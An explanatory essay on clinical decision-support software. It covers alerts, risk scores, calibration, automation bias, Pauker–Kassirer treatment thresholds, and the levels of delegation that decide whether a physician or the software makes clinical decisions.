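# Algorithmic Outputs as Clinical Input or as Decisions: How Physicians and Decision-Support Systems Divide the Work

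## What decision-support systems give to physicians

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses information about a patient to give a clinician an alert, a score, a diagnosis or a recommendation. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics against stored medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who makes the decision.

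Decision-support programs date from the 1970s. The early ones were slow to use, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were seldom used outside universities. Arguments about physician autonomy, and about who would be at fault for following a bad recommendation, date from the same period. Today most decision support is built into the electronic health record and the software physicians use to prescribe drugs and order tests. These systems already contain the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results, and the output often appears as the physician places an order.

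### From alerts to drafted orders

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees decision-support software that counts as a medical device under US law. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) gives dozens of examples of what such software does, and these represent fairly well what physicians see on their screens.

The drug-interaction alert is probably the most familiar output. For example, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, may need an antibiotic. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and raise the risk of bleeding. When the physician orders one of these, the software checks it against the patient's medication list, finds the pair in its table of interactions and shows a warning. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination. Systems differ considerably in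 which pairs trigger a warning and whether the warning interrupts the physician or only appears on the screen. Related alerts check a drug against a disease or test result. In one FDA example, the alert flags low potassium when a physician prescribes the heart drug digoxin.

A risk score is a number that indicates how likely an event is. One FDA example predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the level of a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Another estimates the chance of death or complications in the year after a lung transplant, for use while the surgeon and patient are planning the operation. Deciding whether to treat requires both the score and a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating should do more good than harm.

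Image classification software analyzes a scan, a photograph or a tissue slide. It may mark and measure a suspected nodule on a chest scan, or assign a mammogram to one of the standard categories radiologists use to grade how suspicious the image looks. The radiologist can see the same image and form a separate opinion.

Other systems produce a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, often with the most likely first. For a patient with fever and breathlessness, the list might show pneumonia first, a clot in the lung further down and a rare condition last. Sutton and colleagues write that these systems long had less influence than other decision support, partly because they were inaccurate and partly because physicians had to enter the data by hand. The version FDA describes uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may show a single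 diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

The most complete outputs are drafted plans and orders. A simple example is the order set, a ready-made bundle of tests and treatments for, say, an adult with signs of pneumonia. FDA's guidance describes a more ambitious system that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, including possible drugs, and takes account of other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. FDA expects a health professional to review, revise and finalise the plan. A drafted order may need only a signature, whereas a physician given a risk score still has to choose what to do.

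### What a clinician can check

How far a clinician can check an output depends on how the software produces it. A rule-based system applies IF–THEN statements written by people, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the order is for drug B, show a warning." The clinician can read the rule, compare it with the guideline behind it and confirm that the patient really takes drug A. A statistical model is fitted to the records of past patients and turns a new patient's details into a probability or a category. If it uses only a few inputs, a clinician can often see which ones raised the result. If a machine-learned model takes in every pixel of a scan, nobody can usefully follow the calculation, so the clinician can check only the quality of the input and how well the model performed on earlier patients. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, produces written answers that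 can include reasons and references. The clinician can check each stated fact and open each reference, but the model generates the reasons as text too, and they may not describe how it reached the answer.

Each type has its own weakness. The older medication alerts used fixed thresholds and gave no explicit measure of uncertainty, as Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, and complex or unforeseen cases often needed a human decision. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, describes the danger that LLMs sometimes invent facts and readers can easily fail to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves. This is plausible, but the review identified no study that had tested it directly.

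Some medical products try to make an LLM's answers easier to verify by adding a search step. The software first searches a chosen library of journals and guidelines, and the model then composes its answer from the results and what it learned in training. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, describes one such tool, OpenEvidence, which is free to verified medical professionals in the United States. Its sources include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the journals of the American Medical Association. A physician can read the article behind an answer but still has to judge whether it applies to the patient.

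FDA lists what a clinician needs to check the software's output properly, including the inputs the software used, the method and data behind it, its results in validation studies, and anything missing or odd in the patient's record. FDA asks for this in plain language and without an overload of information, which is hard to do for a complicated model. It also considers a clinician making a time-critical decision unlikely to have time for the check.

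### Measures of accuracy

Clinicians often cannot follow a model's calculation, so they rely heavily on how well it performed on earlier patients. Four measures of that performance are very common.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system leaves unflagged. Low sensitivity means missed cases, and low specificity means false alarms. Many models compute a score, and the developer or the hospital picks the cut-off at which the score triggers a flag. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who have the condition but also more of those who don't, so improving one measure usually worsens the other.

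A physician looking at a flag needs to know how likely this patient is to have the condition. The system's positive predictive value, the share of people it flags who have the condition, provides an estimate. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, this value is lower where the condition is rarer among the people on whom the hospital runs the software, so a figure from a specialist clinic can badly mislead a family doctor.

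A system that outputs probabilities is well calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% probability of a condition have it. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated, for instance if its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. This error may not matter to someone who only wants to know which patients to see first, but it matters when someone compares the probability with a treatment threshold. Calibration is harder to assess for an LLM that writes "likely" or "cannot be excluded", because someone first has to decide what frequency the words stand for.

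### Automation bias

All four measures describe the software alone. In a clinic, a person reads the output, which may affect the mistakes that person makes. One example is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to discount evidence against it.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating and diagnosing faults. The industry had introduced them largely to reduce human error, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied whether the computers were also creating new kinds of error. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues had pilots of computerised cockpits fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. The paper defines the bias as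 the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the cues instead of checking carefully for themselves.

Medicine has borrowed the terms for two errors people make with automated advice. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as withholding a suitable drug because of a mistaken interaction alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a physician prescribes a dangerous drug combination, no warning appears, and nobody checks further. Omission errors are harder to spot in practice because they leave no bad advice on the record. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error in people tested with faulty medication alerts.

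In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka weighed two explanations for why people follow a computer's advice when instruments in plain view contradict it. People might read the instruments and discount them, or they might never consult them. Skitka favoured the second explanation because participants showed no systematic preference for the computer in written scenarios that set its advice and the gauge readings side by side. Skitka found this encouraging, since design and training can get people to look at more evidence, whereas a settled belief that the machine knows best would be much harder to change. But the scenarios involved aeroplanes, cars and a nuclear plant, so they don't establish whether physicians behave the same way. A pilot can check advice against a gauge at a glance, while the evidence against a wrong diagnosis may be scattered through a patient's record, or may not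 exist until somebody orders another test.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. It includes both commission and omission errors, if one counts the system's silence as advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Wong and colleagues give an example: when medication warnings appear often and seldom matter, clinicians lose trust in them and override many, with a higher risk of prescribing errors.

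An override, meaning a clinician's choice to act against the system's advice, is under-reliance only if the advice was right. Overriding wrong advice is what the physician is there to do. A hospital that knows only how often its physicians agree with the software can't tell whether they rely on it too much or too little.

### How widely physicians use these systems

The American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 72% reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure what their practice offers. Much of this use is for paperwork. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from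 12% in 2024.

The figure for diagnosis may be too low, because a physician who types a clinical question into a literature tool might not call that assisted diagnosis. Bagla and colleagues asked about specific tasks in a small survey of clinicians who treat inpatients at one large teaching hospital in Atlanta, conducted in August and September 2025. Of the 54 who responded, 36 used AI tools in clinical work, and 31 of them used the tools to generate differential diagnoses, mostly in under a quarter of cases. The hospital had not endorsed any of the tools. OpenEvidence itself estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

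### Who decides

Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium, most of whom had little experience of decision support built into patient records. Many were willing to hand a good number of their tasks to software, but they still wanted the physician to keep final responsibility, meaning both the authority to make the decision and the duty to answer for it. Some gave reasons, such as the need to understand the patient's condition, and others simply wanted to stay in control.

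A physician's signature under every order would satisfy that rule on paper. But the signature looks the same whether the physician weighed the output against the rest of the evidence or accepted it unread, and whether or not there was time to review it. So we have to settle both who decides and what it takes for the physician to be the one deciding.

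## What makes an output an input and not a decision

A physician diagnosing unaided estimates how likely a disease is and judges what that likelihood calls for, usually without separating the two. In *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about melanoma and concluded that software separates these steps. The algorithm supplies a prediction as an input, and the expert's judgement, including any value judgement, is the decision.

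On this account, an output is an input if a clinician still has to add something before anyone can act on it. Calculating a treatment threshold shows what the clinician adds.

### The treatment threshold

In the 1970s the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treating is better than not treating, assuming that no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the physician either treats or doesn't, which gives four possible results. Each has a utility, a number for how good that result is:

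- U1: the patient has the disease and gets the treatment
- U2: the patient does not have the disease and gets the treatment
- U3: the patient has the disease and goes untreated
- U4: the patient does not have the disease and goes untreated

If p is the probability of disease, the expected utility of treating is pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and the expected utility of not treating is pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treating is better when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to:

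p(U1 − U3) > (1 − p)(U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is B, the net benefit of treating a person who has the disease. The difference U4 − U2 is H, the net harm of treating a person who does not. So the physician should treat when pB > (1 − p)H, or, solving for p, when:

p > H / (H + B)

The lowest probability at which treatment makes sense depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H), and it falls as that ratio rises.

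In an invented example, a score gives two patients the same 8% probability of a disease that seriously harms half of those who have it. A drug cuts that share from 50% to 30%, but it also causes serious bleeding in some of the people who take it, whether or not they have the disease. A bleed is assumed to be as bad as the harm from the disease.

One patient once had a stomach ulcer and has a 2% chance of bleeding on the drug. If this patient has the disease, treatment lowers the chance of serious harm from 50% to 32%, a benefit (B) of 18 percentage points. If not, treatment raises that chance from zero to 2%, a harm (H) of 2 points. The threshold for treating is H/(H + B), or 2/(2 + 18), which is 10%, so it is right to wait when the probability of disease is 8%. The other patient never had an ulcer and has a 1% chance of bleeding. For this patient, B is 19 points and H is 1, so the threshold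 is 5% and it is right to treat at the same 8% probability.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 patients with the ulcer history and an 8% score, 80 have the disease. Treating all 1,000 would prevent about 14 serious harms among those 80 and cause about 18 among the other 920. Among 1,000 patients with the same score but no ulcer history, treatment would prevent about 15 and cause about 9. A score that is perfectly calibrated for both groups can therefore support treating the second group but not the first.

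Better software could find the ulcer in the record and adjust the threshold, and for medical facts like this one it probably should. But the threshold also depends on how the patient feels about the possible results. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Suppose a third patient has no ulcer history but regards a serious bleed as twice as bad as the harm from the disease. That patient's threshold is 10%, so waiting is right. The physician can learn of this preference only by asking the patient and explaining what 8% means, which is itself difficult.

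The physician can often order a test as well. Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two probability thresholds. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks, as well as on the benefits and risks of treatment. A hospital with a quick, safe test may therefore respond to a probability of 8% differently from a clinic without one.

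Physicians haven't used the model widely, and Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from the probabilities at which physicians treat. One explanation they offer is that people apply the formula to the wrong kind of probability. The formula assumes that p is the chance that the patient has a disease now. Many risk scores instead give the chance of a future event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. For those scores, the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. A drug that prevents 40% of events and seriously harms 1% of patients is worth giving when the risk of the event is above 2.5%. In the example above, the same two figures gave a threshold of 5% for the probability of disease. A physician who applied that 5% threshold to the risk of a future event would withhold the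 drug from some people it would help.

An accurate prediction may also call for no treatment. If B is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites an ovarian cancer trial that came close to this. Regular blood tests detected a rise in the tumour marker CA-125 early, which led to earlier chemotherapy, but overall survival did not improve.

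### Thresholds inside alerts

A clinician who gets a yes-or-no alert usually sees only whether the patient is above or below a cut-off. Whoever chose that cut-off also chose a ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H), knowingly or not.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how much the choice of threshold matters with the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They assume that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer the model detects, so detection lowers this risk by 80 percentage points. Surgery for a benign tumour causes severe complications in 5% of women. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

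A developer might instead pick the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest women, which was 31% in the data Wynants and colleagues used. This seemingly neutral choice treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation, which hardly anyone believes. At a cut-off of 6%, the model flags 98% of the cancers and correctly leaves 61% of the benign tumours unflagged. At 31%, the figures are 88% and 85%. A woman with a 20% risk gets a warning at the 6% cut-off but not at 31%, although the model calculates the same risk for her in both cases.

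Conversely, if the probabilities are well calibrated, a cut-off of t implies that B is (1 − t)/t times H. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* applies this to a suggested cut-off for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Starting them at a 7.5% cardiovascular risk implies that misclassifying someone who will have a heart attack or similar event is about 12 times worse than misclassifying someone who won't. A physician needs to know the cut-off, and not just see a red flag, to work out this ratio and ask whether it suits the patient.

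Experts disagree about such ratios even when they have the same evidence. Wynants and colleagues note that US heart associations lowered the accepted threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and that a federal task force later set a higher one. Laboratory cut-offs vary too. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a short 14-year-old boy whose growth-hormone level peaks at 8 on a stimulation test. The usual US cut-off for a normal result is 10, but many other countries use 7, so software could label him deficient in the US and normal in those countries. He might think two extra centimetres of height justify years of injections even if his insurer disagrees.

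An LLM that recommends for or against the injections has no visible cut-off, but its answer reflects a weighing of height against cost and side effects. Yu and colleagues show that a user can shift that weighing by instructing the model to take the perspective of the physician, the insurer or the parents. Without such an instruction, the physician gets the model's default weighing, which depends on its training data and on the people who rated its answers during development.

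Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that classification "is in effect a decision", because a classifier is built on the assumption that all its users weigh errors alike. Harrell compares it to a weather service that announces rain instead of giving a probability, and so decides for people whether carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble. Physicians sometimes reply that they need a yes or a no because they must eventually act or not act. Harrell answers that they can often gather more data, or start a low dose and adjust it later. If a yes or no is necessary, Harrell argues, it should be produced at the bedside, where someone knows what is at stake for the patient.

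This seems right for probabilities near the threshold but matters less for extreme ones. In the bleeding example, the patients' thresholds were 5% and 10%, so a score of 40% would exceed both, and showing "treat" instead of the number would not change the decision. Wynants and colleagues also accept that risk groups tied to recommended actions can help in emergency care, where there is little time to deliberate. A fixed cut-off is most harmful when many patients have probabilities between the lowest and highest reasonable thresholds.

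### Three tests

Following the threshold argument, one way to tell an input from a decision is to look at what the output contains. People who work on clinical software also look at who approves the action and how much the output changes what clinicians do. These three tests can give different results.

The content test classifies an output by whether it states a probability or an action. "8% probability of disease" leaves the physician to decide what probability justifies acting. "Start the drug" already assumes such a threshold, so a physician who accepts the recommendation also accepts the threshold. "High risk" looks like a description of the patient, but someone chose the cutoff, often with an action in mind. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call the term "decision support" a misnomer for most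 such tools because they present ready-made conclusions that compete with the clinician's own judgement. The content test gives this criticism some support, but it doesn't account for the physician's ability to reject a ready-made conclusion.

The authority test asks whose approval puts the output into effect. If nothing happens until a physician agrees, the output is an input, even if it is a complete prescription. This is probably the easiest test to apply, because one can read the answer off the way the hospital has set up the software. But a signature alone can satisfy it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of studies on how nurses and software divide tasks, separates carrying out a task from the authority to approve or stop it, and both of these from the duty to answer for it. Real authority, according to the review, also takes enough information,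 time, competence and independence, and a practical way to stop the process. (The law has its own tests of who made a decision, and they don't always follow this one.)

The influence test is whether the clinician would have acted otherwise without the output. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, likewise list control and influence as separate aspects of how people and algorithms work together. A useful input ought to change some decisions, since a hospital could switch off a risk score that never changed any. So one changed decision doesn't show that the software decided. A more revealing test is whether other facts could still have changed the result. If a physician treats at a risk of 8% but would have waited on learning that the patient had an ulcer, the score was an input, whereas if the physician would have treated regardless, the score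 determined the decision.

An output's influence is also hard to measure by asking users about it. The *ROECSG report*, a survey of AI use in radiation oncology, asked 68 users what role AI played in their work. Forty-one said it only automated tasks, 16 said it informed how they managed patients, 3 said it drove clinical decisions, and 8 were unsure. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. A clinician who has seen the output can't know how the same case would have gone without it, so "unsure" is a reasonable answer. Comparing clinicians who see the output with similar clinicians who don't gives better evidence.

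The tests can give different results for the same output. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance that a man with a failing heart valve will die during or soon after an operation. The prediction is an input by content, because it is a probability, and by authority, because only the surgical team can accept or decline the patient. But the team habitually turns down anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. The prediction counts as a decision by the influence test, because the surgeon reads the number and writes "not a candidate" without comparing the 20% with the risk of leaving the valve alone.

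Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, warn that a risk score can become an "implicit veto". They point out that a 20% risk of death doesn't by itself show that an operation is unacceptable. Someone has to compare it with the risk of not operating, the other treatments available, the length and quality of life the patient could expect, and what the patient wants. They also acknowledge that if a well-validated model consistently outperforms unaided judgement, a surgeon who ignores it out of preference for personal experience may harm patients.

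The disagreement can also go the other way. Software might draft a repeat prescription that the physician was about to write anyway. Judged by its content, the draft looks like a decision because it is an action, but it changed nothing and the physician could have deleted it.

No single test seems sufficient. In the valve case, the authority test correctly identifies who could have offered the operation, but it doesn't show whether anyone considered it. The influence test does show this, but it requires evidence about behaviour that most hospitals don't collect.

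### From A0 to A4

Much of the recent work on clinical autonomy builds on the authority test. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article, proposes a gradient of five levels for AI-driven decision support. A routine task shows how the levels differ. A woman takes 5 mg a day of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and sends in readings from a home cuff. Her readings have averaged 150/92 for two weeks, which is above her target.

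- A0, informational support. The software charts the readings and displays the target beside them. The physician notices the gap and works out what to do.
- A1, advisory decision support. The software recommends raising the dose to 10 mg. A physician who agrees still has to write the prescription.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. The software prepares the 10 mg prescription, ready to send to the pharmacy. It goes nowhere until the physician approves it for this woman.
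- A3, bounded delegated action. The clinic has agreed in advance that the software may raise amlodipine from 5 to 10 mg when the two-week average is above a set limit and the patient reports no side effects. The software sends the prescription and notifies the clinic. Cases outside those limits go to a physician.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The software manages her blood pressure over months. It might add a second drug such as lisinopril, order the kidney and potassium tests which that drug requires, and change the plan as results come in.

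Up to A2, a clinician authorises each action for the particular patient before it happens. From A3, the software can act without that approval. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, draws the same line between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously. Hospitals often describe the two sides as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines a person in the loop as someone who reviews the output and decides whether to use it, and a person on the loop as someone who oversees actions the software has already started.

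Physicians still exercise judgement at A3, but earlier and for a whole group of patients, when the clinic writes a protocol that sets one threshold for everyone it covers. Amlodipine often makes the ankles swell, and some patients would accept slightly higher blood pressure to avoid that. A physician who knows the woman is one of them can withhold the prescription at A2, but at A3 her preference counts only if the protocol accounts for it or she speaks up.

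Another, lower boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that someone can release. The physician has the same authority at both levels, but acting takes less effort at A2. Raising the dose means writing a prescription at A1, but takes only one click at A2. Liu and Liu therefore require the approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A physician who signs forty drafts at the end of a shift without opening them would hardly meet that standard.

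A4 raises a further problem, because the patient may change after the original permission. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that an initial authorisation may not remain sufficient as a patient's condition and goals shift. It proposes that the software's permissions narrow or stop automatically at certain points until a person renews them. If the woman became pregnant, for instance, a previously sensible plan would become dangerous because lisinopril could harm the fetus.

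Each level applies to a particular task and action within a workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. A clinic might let software adjust amlodipine at A3, draft prescriptions for new drugs at A2 and only advise on stopping treatment. Liu and Liu propose that the clinic record these permissions and their conditions in an "automation scope of practice", by analogy with the rules on what a nurse or pharmacist may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how to draw one up by dividing the work into separate tasks and grading each task by its risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on knowing the patient.

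The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 2 is advisory, which is closer to Liu and Liu's A1. Utah's draft legislation has only three classes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The middle class covers software that acts under a written protocol before a clinician reviews the case, and it roughly matches A3.

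Liu and Liu do not treat a higher level as progress, and they say that A1 or A2 may remain right for many tasks. Their examples illustrate how to classify software but do not establish that any level is safe. They leave to independent studies the question of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

The more serious difficulty is that Liu and Liu don't use influence to set the level. They record it as part of a system's description, but assign levels by who can carry out the action and whether someone authorises each case. The heart-surgery score would therefore stay at the bottom of the gradient, at A0 or A1, even if the surgeons always followed it. Leivaditis and colleagues would govern such a score by its actual influence on the decision, with stricter requirements as that influence grew and the consequences became harder to reverse. Their approach accounts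 for the valve patient's case, which the gradient misses. But a hospital can establish who approves an order before it turns on the software, whereas it can learn how much clinicians defer to a score only after they have used it on patients.

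## The view that physicians should weigh the output and decide

Much of the case for leaving decisions to physicians came from people who had tried to build programs that would decide instead. In the early 1970s Jack Myers, a former chair of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, and the computer scientist Harry Pople began work on INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. A physician entered the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, answered the program's follow-up questions and waited for one or more diagnoses.

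Miller later called this the "Greek oracle" model. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blame such ambitious designs for the poor uptake of diagnostic software. The problems were largely practical. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a full analysis took 60 to 90 minutes because the physician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type it in and wait. Few physicians needed that much help, since few "lost all their diagnostic abilities when faced with a difficult case".

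Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1, kept the earlier program's knowledge of diseases but offered it as a set of tools. A physician could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell level, and quickly get 135 ranked possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. Another tool took the physician's own diagnosis and listed the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and those the physician had yet to check. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the change as a move to a "much more interactive and user-controlled approach". *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) calls the physician the system's "pilot" and argues that studies should evaluate the physician and the software together rather than the software alone.

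The complaint about speed is now out of date, because current software can take most of its inputs from the patient's record and answer in seconds. Miller also objected to the oracle for reasons unrelated to speed in a second 1990 paper, subtitled "people, not machines, understand patients' problems". He argues that diagnosis involves much more than matching a disease name to a list of findings. The physician draws out part of the patient's life story, including how the illness began and how it has affected the patient's life, and may have to try a treatment to see whether it works. Miller concludes that the computer can only be an adjunct to the physician.

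### Four reasons for leaving the decision to the physician

Miller's objection is one of at least four reasons for the view. These reasons support different conclusions about what the physician must do, though they are easy to confuse.

INTERNIST-1 had trouble accounting for the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had lower-right pain and fever for a long time before any pain near the navel. The program's input for the two cases differed only in whether the abdominal pain was labeled "acute" or "chronic". A physician who heard both histories would be unlikely to confuse them.

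*From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems* argues that clinicians combine different kinds of information into a coherent "picture of the patient", from which they draw conclusions that they can explain and are responsible for. Software can help by finding patterns in complex data, but it should show which factors led to its advice so that the clinician can check whether they are medically plausible and apply to the patient. *Tasks as needs*, an article on software that reads clinical notes, outlines such a tool for deciding whether a patient with heart failure can leave a rehabilitation hospital. The tool lists and tallies the factors for and against discharge, and the clinician decides what to do.

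The appendicitis example shows a weakness of one program, though, and Pople set out to fix it with new algorithms that could represent time and severity. Myers gave up on them because describing every disease in that much detail would take, by Myers's estimate, a person-century. An LLM can read a note that records where the pain began and where it went. So this reason supports leaving the decision to physicians only as long as they integrate a patient's findings better than software does, which needs to be measured.

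One argument for this view is that physicians know things the record leaves out. A physician interviewed in Ghent by Van Cauwenberge and colleagues said that a patient's file never contains all the necessary data. A dermatologist told Göndöcs and Dörfler that even a patient's anxiety might influence the final judgement. Some of the missing facts are about the physician. A Ghent respondent said the software might recommend the best-researched treatment when both physician and patient would do better with the technique the physician knows best.

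An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2023) describes an elderly Lebanese patient who could name the French kings and their mistresses but not the recently elected American president. Standard mental status tests include naming the president, so the essay argues that AI would have misjudged the patient's memory. But no AI system assessed the patient, and a hurried physician using the same checklist could have made the same mistake.

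*Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* found that family doctors who use cancer risk scores discount a score when another diagnosis seems more likely. This can be good reasoning, since evidence for one explanation of a symptom usually makes the others less probable. If a patient's weight loss began with a new diet that nobody recorded, the score is too high and the doctor should discount it. But a doctor who has merely settled on the first diagnosis that came to mind will also feel that it is more likely than cancer, and the score is meant partly to correct that error.

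This reason is therefore strongest when the physician can name the missing fact, and it weakens as records improve. It can also favour the software. *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, a scoping review, starts from the same observation that clinicians often decide without all the relevant information, but treats it as a reason to use decision support, which can bring together facts scattered across several sources.

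Göndöcs and Dörfler write that decision-making "uses algorithmic analysis, but it is not solely algorithmic analysis". They would leave value judgements about what is at stake to the expert, including the one behind a treatment threshold. For example, one of their dermatologists would "go for safety" and cut out a growth if the software indicated melanoma, even after judging it to be a mole or a less dangerous tumour.

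That is a sensible policy, because missing a melanoma can be fatal and removing a harmless mole leaves only a small scar. But it sits oddly with the view it is meant to support, because this dermatologist operates whenever the software flags a melanoma, even if the mole looks harmless to them. The dermatologist did make the value judgement, but only once, in advance, and from then on a positive output determines what happens.

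The values that matter are also mainly the patient's. Göndöcs and Dörfler noticed that their interviewees made assumptions about what patients would accept from an AI system without asking them. The Ghent physicians almost never mentioned patient autonomy, or any other ethical principle, when they explained their preferences. The argument from values is a good argument for somebody to ask the patient, but it supports the physician's authority only if the physician does ask.

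Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, argue that software should not make the final decision because a wrong decision doesn't affect it and nobody can hold it responsible. When two physicians disagree and one of them settles the matter, we can hold that physician responsible for what follows, but no one would be in that position if the software settled it.

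This establishes that a person must be answerable, but that person needn't be the physician at the bedside. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues discuss a theory of "meaningful human control" by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do and the moral significance of its effects. Neither condition requires direct supervision, and direct supervision doesn't guarantee that either is met.

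The clinic that lets software raise a patient's amlodipine dose within agreed limits might meet both conditions if the protocol allows for side effects and patients' wishes, and if the physician who wrote it understands the risks and accepts responsibility for them. A physician who signs forty drafts without reading them may meet neither condition, despite supervising every prescription.

### What the Ghent physicians wanted to keep

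The physicians in Ghent asked for a less demanding role than the philosophical arguments describe. Their hospital was about to introduce a records system with built-in decision support, and Van Cauwenberge and colleagues gave them 30 statements about what such software might do in four clinical situations. Two involved drug orders, one involved a diagnostic problem with scans to order and interpret, and one was a complex case. The physicians sorted the statements and explained their thinking aloud.

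Most respondents separated administrative tasks, which software could take over, from clinical tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing, which they had doubts about automating. One called the administrative tasks "banal" and "trivial". But nobody could say clearly which tasks were administrative and which were clinical. Surgeons regarded some tasks as inessential that other physicians considered central to the job, and respondents differed over whether a patient's psychological and social problems were clinical work at all. The distinction seems to depend more on what each physician regards as the real job than on the task or the software.

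They agreed more on final responsibility. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues found three conditions in what they said:

- The physician should have a sense of being in charge.
- The physician should have a general grasp of the advice, though not of how the software arrived at it.
- The physician should be able to overrule the software at any time.

The first condition is weaker than it looks, because respondents cared more about feeling in control than about having control. A well-designed screen could make physicians feel in control even if they accepted every recommendation. The second condition would also be fairly easy to satisfy. Only the power to overrule guarantees the physician any real authority, and several respondents were willing to limit it. They preferred that physicians have to give a reason for overruling the system, and one thought that blocking some actions would be useful against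 "cowboys". Others disagreed strongly, including one who said, "I always want to do what I want."

When physicians must give a reason for departing from the software's advice, they keep the final say only if neither the software nor a manager can reject that reason. Even if the software accepts anything they type, the hospital gets a record of why they depart from the advice. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues conclude that the respondents wanted only a very limited form of control.

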